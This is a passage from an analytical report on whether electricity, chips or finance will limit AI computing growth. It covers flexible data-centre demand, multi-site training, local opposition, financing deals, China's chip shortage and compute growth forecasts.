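The economic case for flexible demand is stronger than the field evidence. In 2025 the software company Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster in Phoenix, Arizona, by 25% for three hours during peak demand, while keeping job slowdowns within agreed limits. The trial supports the idea that AI clusters can use less power when demand peaks, but 256 GPUs draw well under a megawatt, and some of the cuts in Duke's scenarios would have to be more than 50%.

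Grid operators also have to trust that the cut will happen every time. A generator that fails to start is one of many, but a gigawatt site that fails to cut its demand at the peak could cause the shortage the cut was meant to prevent. FERC's orders therefore require customers on flexible service to install controls that keep their demand within the approved limit. The cut also has to be gradual, since PJM has already had trouble with data centres that dropped off the grid all at once. If a site cuts its grid demand by starting diesel generators, the exhaust pollutes the air nearby, often on hot days when air quality is already poor.

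A power plant can also connect before its grid upgrades are built if its owner agrees to switch it off when lines are full. Texas makes this the default, which is a large part of why its queue moves fastest. Elsewhere, developers choose the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of requested capacity, because plants with flexible connections forfeit payments for being available at peaks. Data centre developers have more to gain from connecting quickly, but they will also weigh what they give up.

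### Which AI work can pause or move

Training can stop and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and inference can move to another region. Long and Lee put the delay between New York and Tokyo at about 170 milliseconds each way, which a user would hardly notice in an answer that takes 20 seconds to write. Moving work requires spare chips elsewhere, and a company short of computing capacity has few. The spare chips also need to be far away, because a heatwave can strain a whole region at once.

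An operator can adjust its power demand more easily if it runs different kinds of work. It can pause training while its chatbot keeps running, or stop generating attempts for reinforcement learning, which tolerates interruptions well. This works even if all its chips are the same type. Mixed hardware can make it harder to move jobs between sites, because a job can run only on chips its software supports.

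One advantage of mixed hardware is that the operator can switch off the least efficient chips first. Suppose a 1 GW site splits its power equally between H100s and GB200s. At the whole-site ratios calculated earlier, cutting 130 MW from the H100s would reduce the site's computing by about 10%, while cutting the same amount from the GB200s would reduce it by about 16%.

Power caps do better than either. Meta's simulations imply that lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts saves about 13% of its power, including its share of other equipment, and reduces output by 5%. A site full of identical GB200s could therefore make the same cut while losing half as much output as it would by switching off old chips. Meta's existing caps already achieve much of this saving.

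The amount of power saved by pausing work also depends on the chip. A Cerebras CS-3 draws a lot of power when idle, so pausing its work saves little unless the operator switches the machine off.

### Spreading one training run over distant sites

A company that cannot get 10 GW at one site might be able to get 1 GW at each of ten sites. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a design for a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen or more sites linked by long-distance optical fibre.

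The simplest way to do it is to keep a full copy of the model at every site and give each site different text. The sites then have to combine their gradients at each step. The traffic depends on the size of the model:

data each site sends per step = 2 × (sites − 1) ÷ sites × parameters × bytes per number

With ten sites and a hypothetical model of 10 trillion parameters, at 16 bits per number, each site would send 36 TB per step. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange data throughout it, that is about 29 terabits a second per site. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry tens of terabits a second, so a few pairs would be enough. The same exchange would take four hours over the 20 Gb/s link that Wang and colleagues used to split inference between two data centres.

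The distance between sites matters less than the capacity of the links connecting them. Light covers 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. Ten sites in a ring, each 1,000 kilometres from the next, would pass data along 18 times per training step, for a total delay of 90 milliseconds, or under 1% of a ten-second step. Splitting individual layers between sites would be far too slow, because chips would have to exchange data many times within each step.

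Sites can also run many training steps on their own before they combine results. Combining results once every 100 steps would cut the traffic to about 0.3 terabits a second, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

Epoch AI still expected companies to build large single sites first. A single campus needs one set of permits and one operating team, and engineers can divide the model among its chips however they like. Spreading the work over ten sites requires ten connections, and a fault at one site can delay the other nine unless the software can keep running without it. The fibre between sites costs little compared with the tens of billions of dollars of chips at each one. Splitting becomes attractive when adding another gigawatt at the same site would take years longer than getting one elsewhere.

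If the sites had different chips, each would also need a share of the text that matched its speed.

### Local opposition and permits

More sites also mean more communities to persuade. On November 3, 2026, US voters opposed data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. Places that hold such votes probably have unusually strong opposition, so the results overstate national opposition. A summer survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center is a better guide to national opinion. It found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

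Electricity bills are a large part of the dispute. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area in 2025 and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise, passed on in full, would add 6–10% to the bill. Feng and You also found that data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth on four grids that year. The burden was heaviest for lower-income and rural households.

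In PJM's territory, the cost of securing enough generating capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year. Data centres caused only part of the increase. Works in Progress cites an estimate that the bill would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's connection queue had been connected.

FERC's minimum payments would shift some of the cost of new lines to data centres, but the states set retail rates and have most of the authority to protect households. Some states now require data centres to bring their own power. That may ease concern about bills, but it puts a power plant in the neighbourhood as well as a data centre, and a gas plant needs its own air permit.

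## Whether power, chips or money limits the build-out

Connection queues and local opposition make electricity hard to get, but more electricity would produce more AI computing only if companies also had the chips and the money to use it.

### Signs of a binding constraint

The number of chips an operator can run is the smallest of three quantities:

chips running = the smallest of (chips delivered, power available ÷ power per chip, budget ÷ cost per installed chip)

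One gigawatt runs about 714,000 H100s. An operator with that much power can't use more chips if it already has 800,000, and can't use a larger grid connection if it has only 600,000. In *The AI Power Surge*, the Washington think tank CSIS models the whole US industry under the same three limits: hardware, electric power and financing.

Several signs can help to identify the limit, though each has other possible causes.

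| Sign | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips wait for power | Power is short | Normal time for shipping and installation |
| Powered halls stand empty | Chips are short | Too few customers, or a poor location |
| An input's price rises sharply | That input is short | Higher production costs, or demand from other industries |
| Sites open late | The last thing to arrive was short | Construction mistakes |

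Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of Google's computing capacity was in operation at the end of 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that chips were waiting for power, because a fast-growing fleet always includes many chips that have only just arrived. If a fleet doubles every nine months, as world sales do, and each chip takes *d* months to start operating, the share in operation is 2^(−d/9). A delay of just under five months gives 69%, and one of about four months gives Meta's 74%. Shipping, installation and testing could explain much of that delay without any shortage of electricity.

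Late openings are just as hard to interpret. The Information reports that setbacks at large US sites include a transformer in need of rebuilding, a fibre installation that flooded an aquifer and a gas pipeline with no room left. Limits on chatbot use are weaker evidence still, because a company with chips to spare might also impose them to save money. According to an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so heavy users of a $20 subscription can cost more than they pay.

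Companies also plan around the shortages they expect. An operator that knows it will have only 1 GW of power next year orders chips for 1 GW, so power can limit its build-out even when no chips sit uninstalled.

### The case that power binds in the United States

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) calls electricity the binding constraint on American AI computing. It says the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own. That would be direct evidence of a power limit, but the paper names no company and gives no number of chips. Its evidence about waiting times is firmer. A new site in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, can wait up to seven years for power.

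The combined rating of US power plants had risen by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, while demand had barely grown. But much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. PJM, the eastern grid operator, therefore counts only part of each plant's rating: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. By these figures, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. Applying PJM's percentages to the whole country, CSIS finds that effective capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk.

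The same percentages give a rough estimate of what new plants could add by 2030. The table assumes that solar and wind construction continues at 2024 rates for five years.

| New supply | Rated capacity | Effective capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 30–70 GW | 23–55 GW |
| Solar | 150 GW | 20 GW |
| Onshore wind | 25 GW | 9 GW |
| Reactor restarts and upgrades | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| Total | 210–250 GW | 57–89 GW |

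SemiAnalysis data in the same paper suggest that more than 80 GW of US data centres could open by 2030. New power supply might therefore fall well short or roughly keep up, depending almost entirely on how many gas plants developers finish. The estimate leaves out batteries, which would ease a shortage, as well as growing demand from factories and electric heating, which would also draw on the new supply.

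Coal plant closures could also reduce the power available to data centres, because utilities have to replace the lost capacity before they serve new customers. Before the AI boom, forecasters expected 70–100 GW of coal plants to close by 2035. Owners are now delaying many of those closures, which helps data centres in the short run. But 70% of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old, so the plants will still need replacing.

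Arshad reports a simpler comparison from the insurance broker Howden. Since 2000, power supplied to US data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so growth of 19% uses about 1% of the grid's capacity, or half of what the grid adds in a year. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's annual growth by about 2030. AI data centres have recently grown much faster than 19% a year, so that point could come sooner.

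Power shortages can appear regionally before they appear nationally. Axios describes a projection that PJM's grid, which serves 67 million people, will have a sizeable shortfall in effective capacity through the end of the decade. Spare power in another region helps only if there are lines to carry it.

Industry leaders also say power is the limit. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI a power-limited industry, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agrees. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons" when asked what would do most to speed up the supply of computing. These executives know their own supply problems well, but Huang also has a commercial reason to stress power, because customers short of it should be willing to pay more for efficient chips. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* likewise argues that output per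 joule now matters more than having the smallest transistors.

### Electricity is cheap compared with chips

In the December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. One reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford to power them.

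Suppose a site draws 1 GW all year and pays $60 per megawatt-hour:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 = $0.53 billion a year

If the site cost $35 billion and its owner writes that off over five years, the capital costs $7 billion a year. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total from $7.53 billion to $8.05 billion, or 7%. The result does not depend much on the exact cost of the site:

| Cost per gigawatt | Basis | Increase if electricity doubles in price |
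|---|---|---|
| $27 billion | Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, at 1.15 GW of facility power | 9% |
| $35 billion | Round figure | 7% |
| $45 billion | Debt raised for Anthropic's TPUs and the buildings to house them | 5.5% |
| $50 billion | Huang's upper estimate, as reported by The Information | 5% |

The Anthropic figure comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of how Anthropic is paying for its expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of data centres. Once the TPU loans are fully drawn, interest on the two parts with published fixed rates would be $1.76 billion a year, over three times the electricity bill in the example.

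Recent price rises would not deter such a buyer. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and data centres caused up to a quarter of the increase, according to a market monitor cited by Ostrovsky. From a starting price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a 76% rise adds $0.4 billion, or about 5%, to the annual cost of the 1 GW site. Households and factories are likely to cut back long before data centres do.

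Delay costs far more, because a year without power would waste the $7 billion, enough to pay the site's normal electricity bill for 13 years. If the site's output is worth at least what the site costs to own and run, the owner would be better off paying up to about $860 per megawatt-hour than leaving it idle. This explains why xAI accepted the high running costs of mobile gas generators in Memphis, where it brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days.

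Operators of cheaper chips cannot afford to pay as much for power. At the prices and densities given earlier, a gigawatt of computing equipment contains about $5 billion of Trainium2 chips or $16–21 billion of Nvidia's GB200s. Buildings and networks add to both figures, but electricity is a larger share of the total cost with Trainium. The share is even larger for old chips that their owners have already written off. If power became very expensive, operators would switch those off first.

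### Why money does not always shorten the wait

When the number of turbines or transformers is fixed, one company can get them sooner by outbidding another, but higher bids do not increase the supply. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own. OpenAI was spending heavily on data centres at the time, so a lack of money was probably not the obstacle.

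CSIS reports that a gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but that a developer ordering equipment in 2025 would probably have to wait until 2030 or later to open it. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) found that getting around the shortage of gas turbines had been far easier than many had feared. After a delay, high prices brought in new suppliers, including Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä, which sold fuel cells and engines to companies that could not get large turbines.

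SemiAnalysis's forecast combines parts of both arguments. The firm agrees that the grid cannot add capacity fast enough, but expects annual US data-centre additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030, with on-site plants powering well over half of new capacity from 2028. It also considers many headlines about delayed data centres overblown. CSIS took its demand forecast from SemiAnalysis, so the two disagree mainly about how quickly supply can respond. SemiAnalysis had an extra year of evidence, but most of the on-site plants in its forecast do not exist yet, and each will need fuel and permits.

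Developers cannot pay to shorten some delays. They normally cannot buy a better place in a first-come, first-served connection queue, and a higher bid does not make a regulator decide sooner. PJM's members and board also have to agree on new rules, and The Information reports that in one round, none of 12 proposals for handling demand growth won approval.

Existing power plants can cover part of the gap. In the high-demand scenario of Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), various obstacles keep most new generation from arriving by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants run more. These plants have plenty of spare capacity outside peak hours. The US coal fleet produced 42% of its maximum output in 2023, down from 61% in 2014. Running all 188 GW at the 2014 rate would add about 313 TWh a year, enough to meet 36 GW of constant demand. It would also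 cause a lot of pollution, and it would not help on the hottest afternoons, when most of those plants already run. Data centres would still need to cut their demand at those times or bring their own supply.

Power could become a harder limit in the 2030s. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) notes that if US AI data centres reach 50 GW by 2030 and keep growing at the same rate, they will need 500 GW by 2035. That is more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton argues that companies would have to start investing in new supply now to meet that demand.

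At $35 billion per gigawatt, another 450 GW would cost almost $16 trillion, or over $3 trillion a year for five years. The annual cost would be around 9% of current US GDP. Cheaper chips would reduce it, but a trend that reaches a power limit on this scale would probably reach a financial limit too.

The evidence suggests that, for the next few years, power limits will largely determine where and when particular US sites open, and will force companies into expensive workarounds. It is less clear that they will reduce total AI computing by much, since companies have kept finding ways to run more chips.

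### Chips and memory

Google's situation is some evidence that chips can be scarcer than power. The analyst who said that Google does not have enough TPUs to fill its data centres was describing powered halls without chips. CSIS described the opposite problem, chips without enough power, for the largest cloud companies as a group. Both could be right, since companies differ and the two situations may be a year or more apart, but neither source gives figures.

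Demand for H100s has stayed strong enough that Epoch AI expects CoreWeave to keep its own, even though replacing H100s with GB200s would give an operator over 50% more computing from the same grid connection. If power were the only thing in short supply, operators would be retiring H100s quickly. The continued demand suggests that new chips are scarce or expensive enough to make the old ones worth the electricity they use.

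World sales of AI computing capacity double roughly every nine months, or grow about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so the power needed for each year's new chips grows by about 1.8 times. Buyers would be unlikely to keep increasing their orders at this rate if they could not get power for the chips. The trend does not show how many more chips they would buy if factories could make them.

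Dylan Patel, who leads SemiAnalysis, expects chips to become a tighter limit than power. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of an interview, Patel thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year without much trouble, and that shortages of logic chips and especially of HBM will hold AI back by 2030. The summary gives little of his reasoning. There is also much less direct evidence about chip factories and memory than about the grid, whose operators publish their queues and forecasts.

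Such a shortage could last, because all the main chip designers need the same inputs and cannot easily replace them. A GPU designed around HBM would have to be redesigned to use another kind of memory, whereas a data centre that cannot get a turbine can use fuel cells or several engines instead.

Running prefill on chips with GDDR memory can help when HBM is scarce. In the SPAD simulation, this reduces the HBM required by 72% for coding requests but only 26% for conversations, which need more decode. An operator short of HBM therefore has a stronger reason to buy separate prefill chips than one short of power, because SPAD offered the latter little more than ordinary power caps did.

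### Finance

Building at this pace takes more money than the AI developers earn. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI describes how Anthropic still secured nearly that much in debt, and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI computing.

For the chips, a company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If it stops paying, the lenders can take the proceeds from selling the hardware. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, guarantees most of the debt:

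| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they never lend far more than the value of the hardware they can claim. Those who lent the $4.5 billion without a guarantee accepted the risk of Anthropic failing in return for 2.75 percentage points more interest than on A2. Part of that difference compensates them for being repaid last, so the guarantee is worth less than the full 2.75 points.

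The data centres are financed in a similar way. Five projects borrowed against future rent from the cloud company Fluidstack, which passes the capacity on to Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders to one project, Lake Mariner in New York State, still charge 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests that the lenders worry about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's support.

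Anthropic's revenue rose to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, which made the loans look much safer than they had when investors agreed to them. Borrowing has since accelerated. Forkast, a trade publication, counted $71 billion of private credit for Anthropic within two months.

This is good evidence that a leading developer could raise money in 2026, but it does not show that the method can keep expanding. Broadcom's exposure on the first deal is at most $29 billion for roughly 1 GW. On the same terms, guarantees for the 20 GW planned by the end of 2028 would come to about $580 billion, or 29 times Broadcom's AI chip revenue in 2025. Its exposure shrinks as customers repay, and later loans may need less support, but only if lenders start to trust the AI companies themselves. The hardware is poor protection in a crash, because a fall in demand large enough to bankrupt Anthropic would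 also reduce the resale value of its TPUs.

Smaller cloud companies such as Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which have much less income from other businesses than Google or Microsoft, run into financial limits sooner. In a write-up of a panel with executives from the three companies, The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment from the Gulf states, though it would probably not derail the build-out.

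For the industry as a whole, spending is already large enough to limit further acceleration. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest US technology companies' spending on computing clusters for the year at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach about 16% of today's GDP in 2029. With worldwide capital spending on AI close to $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI argues that a sharp acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

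Spending forecasts differ widely. Citigroup expects the large technology companies to invest more than $2.8 trillion in AI infrastructure through 2029, while a Brookings study projects $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032, according to Arshad. At Citigroup's total, spending would barely grow beyond the 2026 level that Carnegie reports. The Brookings figure averages about $1.3 trillion a year.

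### China has power but too few chips

China has the opposite problem from the one CSIS describes in the United States. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and reported that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). Yet Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (Dan Wang, 2026) estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China.

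China is adding far more power capacity than the United States, even after a heavy discount for wind and solar. China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large power plants and storage of all kinds, according to *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches. Even if China's additions were all solar and earned only PJM's 13% rating, they would provide 56 GW of effective capacity. This is only a rough check, because PJM's ratings describe American conditions.

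China's AI chips need far less power than the effective capacity the country added in a single year. If China has about 10% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, those chips would need about 2.8 GW at an H100's efficiency. Chips half as efficient would need 5.6 GW, about a tenth of that year's added capacity.

Export controls are the main reason for the shortage of chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that Washington has influence over who can buy the world's best AI chips because Taiwan's TSMC makes them with equipment from the United States and its allies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up with American ones that year, but still described the larger and more advanced stock of US chips as a lasting advantage. By Wang's estimate, Chinese models were still six to nine months behind in November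 2026. The seven-to-one US advantage in chips has therefore not produced a comparably large lead in models.

Cheap electricity can partly make up for inefficient hardware. Since November 2025, the Chinese government has offered electricity discounts of up to 50% to data centres that use domestic chips, according to the newsletter *The Real AI Bottleneck*. A 50% discount offsets the added electricity cost of a chip that uses twice as much electricity for the same work. But electricity is such a small part of the total cost that the discount cannot make up for much higher spending on chips and buildings, and it does not help a company that cannot get enough chips.

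China also has spare data-centre capacity. The same newsletter reports that many sites in the west of the country run at only 20–30% of capacity, and cites an MIT Technology Review finding that at least 150 completed sites could not find customers. A lack of advanced chips is part of the reason, but many of these sites are also too far from users for services that need quick responses, and some developers misjudged demand. Training does not need to be near users, so a Chinese company that obtained more chips could probably use some of this capacity without waiting years for a grid connection.

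## How forecasts turn power limits into compute growth

Forecasters who expect electricity to limit AI must also estimate how much computing that electricity will support in later years. This depends on how fast chips improve and how fast companies can connect new power. Published forecasts also differ in what they count.

### The growth rule

The formula for a site's useful output also works for growth, with each factor as a yearly multiple:

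compute growth = power growth × efficiency growth × utilisation growth

Efficiency here means peak operations per joule. The rule for total operations in one training run has a fourth factor, growth in the length of the run.

The ten-month doubling that Epoch AI found in the IT power of the largest AI site is growth of 2^(12/10), or 2.3 times, a year. Leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Peak capacity does not depend on utilisation, so the computing capacity of the largest site should grow by:

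2.3 × 1.4 = 3.2 times a year, or a doubling every 7.1 months

The observed record has grown at almost the same rate, 3.3 times a year, also doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at Google's Papillion site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026.

However, Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing capacity from their power, so the two results are not independent. The match mainly confirms that chips at the record sites have improved about as fast as the leading chips on the market. The trend is also based on only ten records. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and opening dates within the likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

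The choice of efficiency trend matters less. Using the 26% annual improvement of a broader set of chips, instead of 40%, would lower the growth of the largest site from 3.2 to 2.9 times a year. Better utilisation can add to useful output, but not indefinitely. Raising it from 30% to 60% doubles output once, which equals about seven months of growth at the current rate.

The same rule applies to a company. OpenAI's data-centre power grew 9.5-fold in two years, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from better chips, which works out to about a third more computing per watt each year.

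For training runs, duration has been an important part of growth. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Total training compute has grown 5 times a year, so the rule gives:

power growth = 5 ÷ (1.4 efficiency × 1.4 duration) = 2.6 times a year

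If runs stop getting longer and power keeps growing at that rate, training compute will grow only 3.6-fold a year. For compute to keep growing 5-fold a year, power would have to grow 3.6-fold a year.

### What the forecasts count

Current trends and forecasts include growth rates from 1.14 to 5 times a year, mostly because they describe different things:

| What the figure covers | What it measures | Growth per year |
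|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run | Total operations | 5 times since 2020 |
| One frontier training run | Power | 2.2 times in the past, 2.2–2.9 times forecast to 2030 |
| Largest site | Peak computing capacity | 3.3 times since August 2024 |
| Largest site | IT power | 2.3 times since mid-2024 |
| One company, OpenAI | Peak computing capacity | About 4 times in 2024 and 2025 |
| All AI chips in the world | Peak computing capacity | 3 times in 2025 |
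| AI chips sold each quarter | Peak computing capacity | 2.5 times since 2024 |
| AI-focused data centres | Electricity used | 1.5 times in 2025, 1.25 times forecast to 2030 |
| All data centres | Electricity used | 1.17 times in 2025, 1.14 times forecast to 2030 |

A company's computing can grow faster than the world total if the company rents a larger share of the chips. The computing used for a training run can grow faster than the company's fleet if the run uses a larger share of the fleet or lasts longer. Electricity use grows more slowly than computing because new chips are more efficient. Figures for all data centres also include much ordinary computing, which grows slowly.

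### The largest sites until 2028

Sites now under construction suggest that the record for computing power at a single site will grow more slowly for the next year or so. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects no site to be much bigger until the second half of 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids should then reach 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

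Epoch AI calls this a return to the trend, and the fitted trend is loose enough to be consistent with that description. But growth of 3.3 times a year from August 2024 would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record would grow about 2.2 times a year.

The power figures support the same conclusion. In November 2026 the largest site by IT power was Amazon's New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW. It has only about half as much computing capacity as Colossus 2, which draws less power but has more efficient chips. The largest planned site Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Between those dates, the power of the largest site would grow about 1.7 times a year. If efficiency also improves by 40% a year, computing capacity would grow 2.4 times a year.

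Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, so later projects could in principle close the gap. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most sites that will open by mid-2028 should already be under construction, though existing sites may still expand. Epoch AI considers delays more likely than accelerations. After reviewing the known candidates, it expects the record to grow no faster than the current trend through 2028.

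An older Epoch AI study, quoted by Human Progress, found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year, and projected that the largest would need 9 GW in 2030. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW is on that trend, since three more doublings would bring it to about 8 GW by late 2029. Fairwater Wisconsin would fall somewhat behind that trend.

### The largest training run in 2030

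In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 2 × 10^29 operations and need more than 5 GW of power. Epoch was estimating what would be feasible, not predicting that a company would pay for it.

The hardware is so far on course. At 30% utilisation for nine months, a run of that size would need:

2 × 10^29 ÷ (23.7 million seconds × 0.3 × 1.979 × 10^15) = 14 million H100-equivalents

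This assumes 8-bit arithmetic throughout. At 16 bits, the number would double. Under the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could perform 2 × 10^28 operations, a tenth of the target, and Hyperion could perform about 5 × 10^28 in 2028. At Hyperion's planned efficiency, 14 million H100-equivalents would need about 6 GW of IT power, so the 2024 figure of more than 5 GW still looks reasonable.

Actual training runs are further behind. Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier run, about 10^26 operations, is a two-thousandth of the target. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 5 times a year from mid-2026, it would reach the target in early 2031, and at 4 times a year, near the end of 2031. This comparison is rough because developers have published little about the size of their largest runs since early 2025. The sites may well exist by 2030, but a developer would have to dedicate several of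 the world's largest to the run for most of a year.

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute that works with the electricity industry, published a forecast of how much power the largest run would need. They started from training compute, which they expected to keep growing 4–5 times a year, and worked backwards:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

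They expected efficiency to keep improving at its past rate, and runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year because developers want to try new ideas quickly. With middle values, the formula gives power growth of 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8 times a year. That is close to the top of their range, and the bottom is the past growth in power, 2.2 times a year.

At these rates, a little over 100 MW in 2025 grows to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030, because a modest difference in yearly growth compounds over five years. Epoch AI explains that the higher figure assumes developers add chips when they can no longer lengthen their training runs. They might instead accept slower growth in training compute, which would need less power.

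The forecast describes demand and does not model whether utilities and equipment makers could supply that much power. Epoch AI warns that the upper end may not be feasible. Planned sites make the lower end plausible. Fairwater Wisconsin is planned to reach 2.3 GW in 2028, and growth from there by a factor of about 1.3 a year would bring a single site to 4 GW by 2030. Reaching 16 GW by then would take a factor of 2.7 a year, which is faster than recent growth. A training run that large would probably have to use several sites, which Google DeepMind has already done at a smaller scale.

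### World forecasts: AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published in April 2025. Its estimates of hardware come from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, who starts with chip factories instead of power:

growth in AI computing = 1.35 (performance per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) ≈ 2.25 times a year

Dean expected advanced packaging and HBM to limit production. Manufacturers would roughly double their capacity for both each year, but newer chips would be harder to make, which cut the yearly gain to 1.65 times. Ordinary chip manufacturing had spare capacity, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC in 2023 and would use no more than about 40% by 2027. After that, Dean expected a shortage of manufacturing capacity to slow growth in chip area to about 1.25 times a year.

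Dean then calculated the power these chips would need, without asking whether they could get it. The results can be compared with Epoch AI's later estimates for the end of 2025:

| End of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, million H100-equivalents | 18 | About 20 sold, 12–16 running |
| Power of all AI data centres | 15 GW | About 30 GW |

Dean's chip forecast was good, if slightly low, but the power forecast was too low by half. Much of the error in the power forecast comes from overheads. Dean assumed 1,000 watts of data-centre power for each H100, but a whole site needs 1,530 to 1,780 watts per H100.

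Dean forecast 100 million H100-equivalents and 62 GW for the end of 2027. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the world will pass 100 million in the third quarter of that year. Those chips would probably need more than 62 GW. The 20 million sold by the end of 2025 account for 30 GW, and another 80 million would take about 40 GW at Hyperion's planned efficiency or 90 GW at Abilene's. The total would be 70–120 GW.

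The forecast for the leading company also looks reasonable. Dean expected it to use about 10 GW by December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

Dean's estimates of single training runs have held up less well. In the scenario, the leading company finishes a run of 4 × 10^27 operations in February 2026, about 40 times Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier run. Dean assumed the company would use 40% of its computing for training runs. OpenAI seems to have used a smaller share, since most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final runs. A forecast that overestimates this share can be far too high for the largest model even if it is right about the world's chips.

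AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team's early 2026 review of its scenario, puts progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure covers AI progress in general and is not a revised estimate of future chip numbers. The team also expected growth in training compute to slow, and gave this as a reason to expect later progress to be slower too.

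### World forecasts: electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts electricity use rather than chips. It projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that shortages of electrical equipment, grid connections and chips have made faster growth less likely in the near term, despite booming investment. The agency sees more room for high growth after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

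A tripling in five years is growth of about 25% a year. By the growth rule, with 40% efficiency gains and steady utilisation:

1.25 × 1.4 = 1.7 times as much AI computing each year

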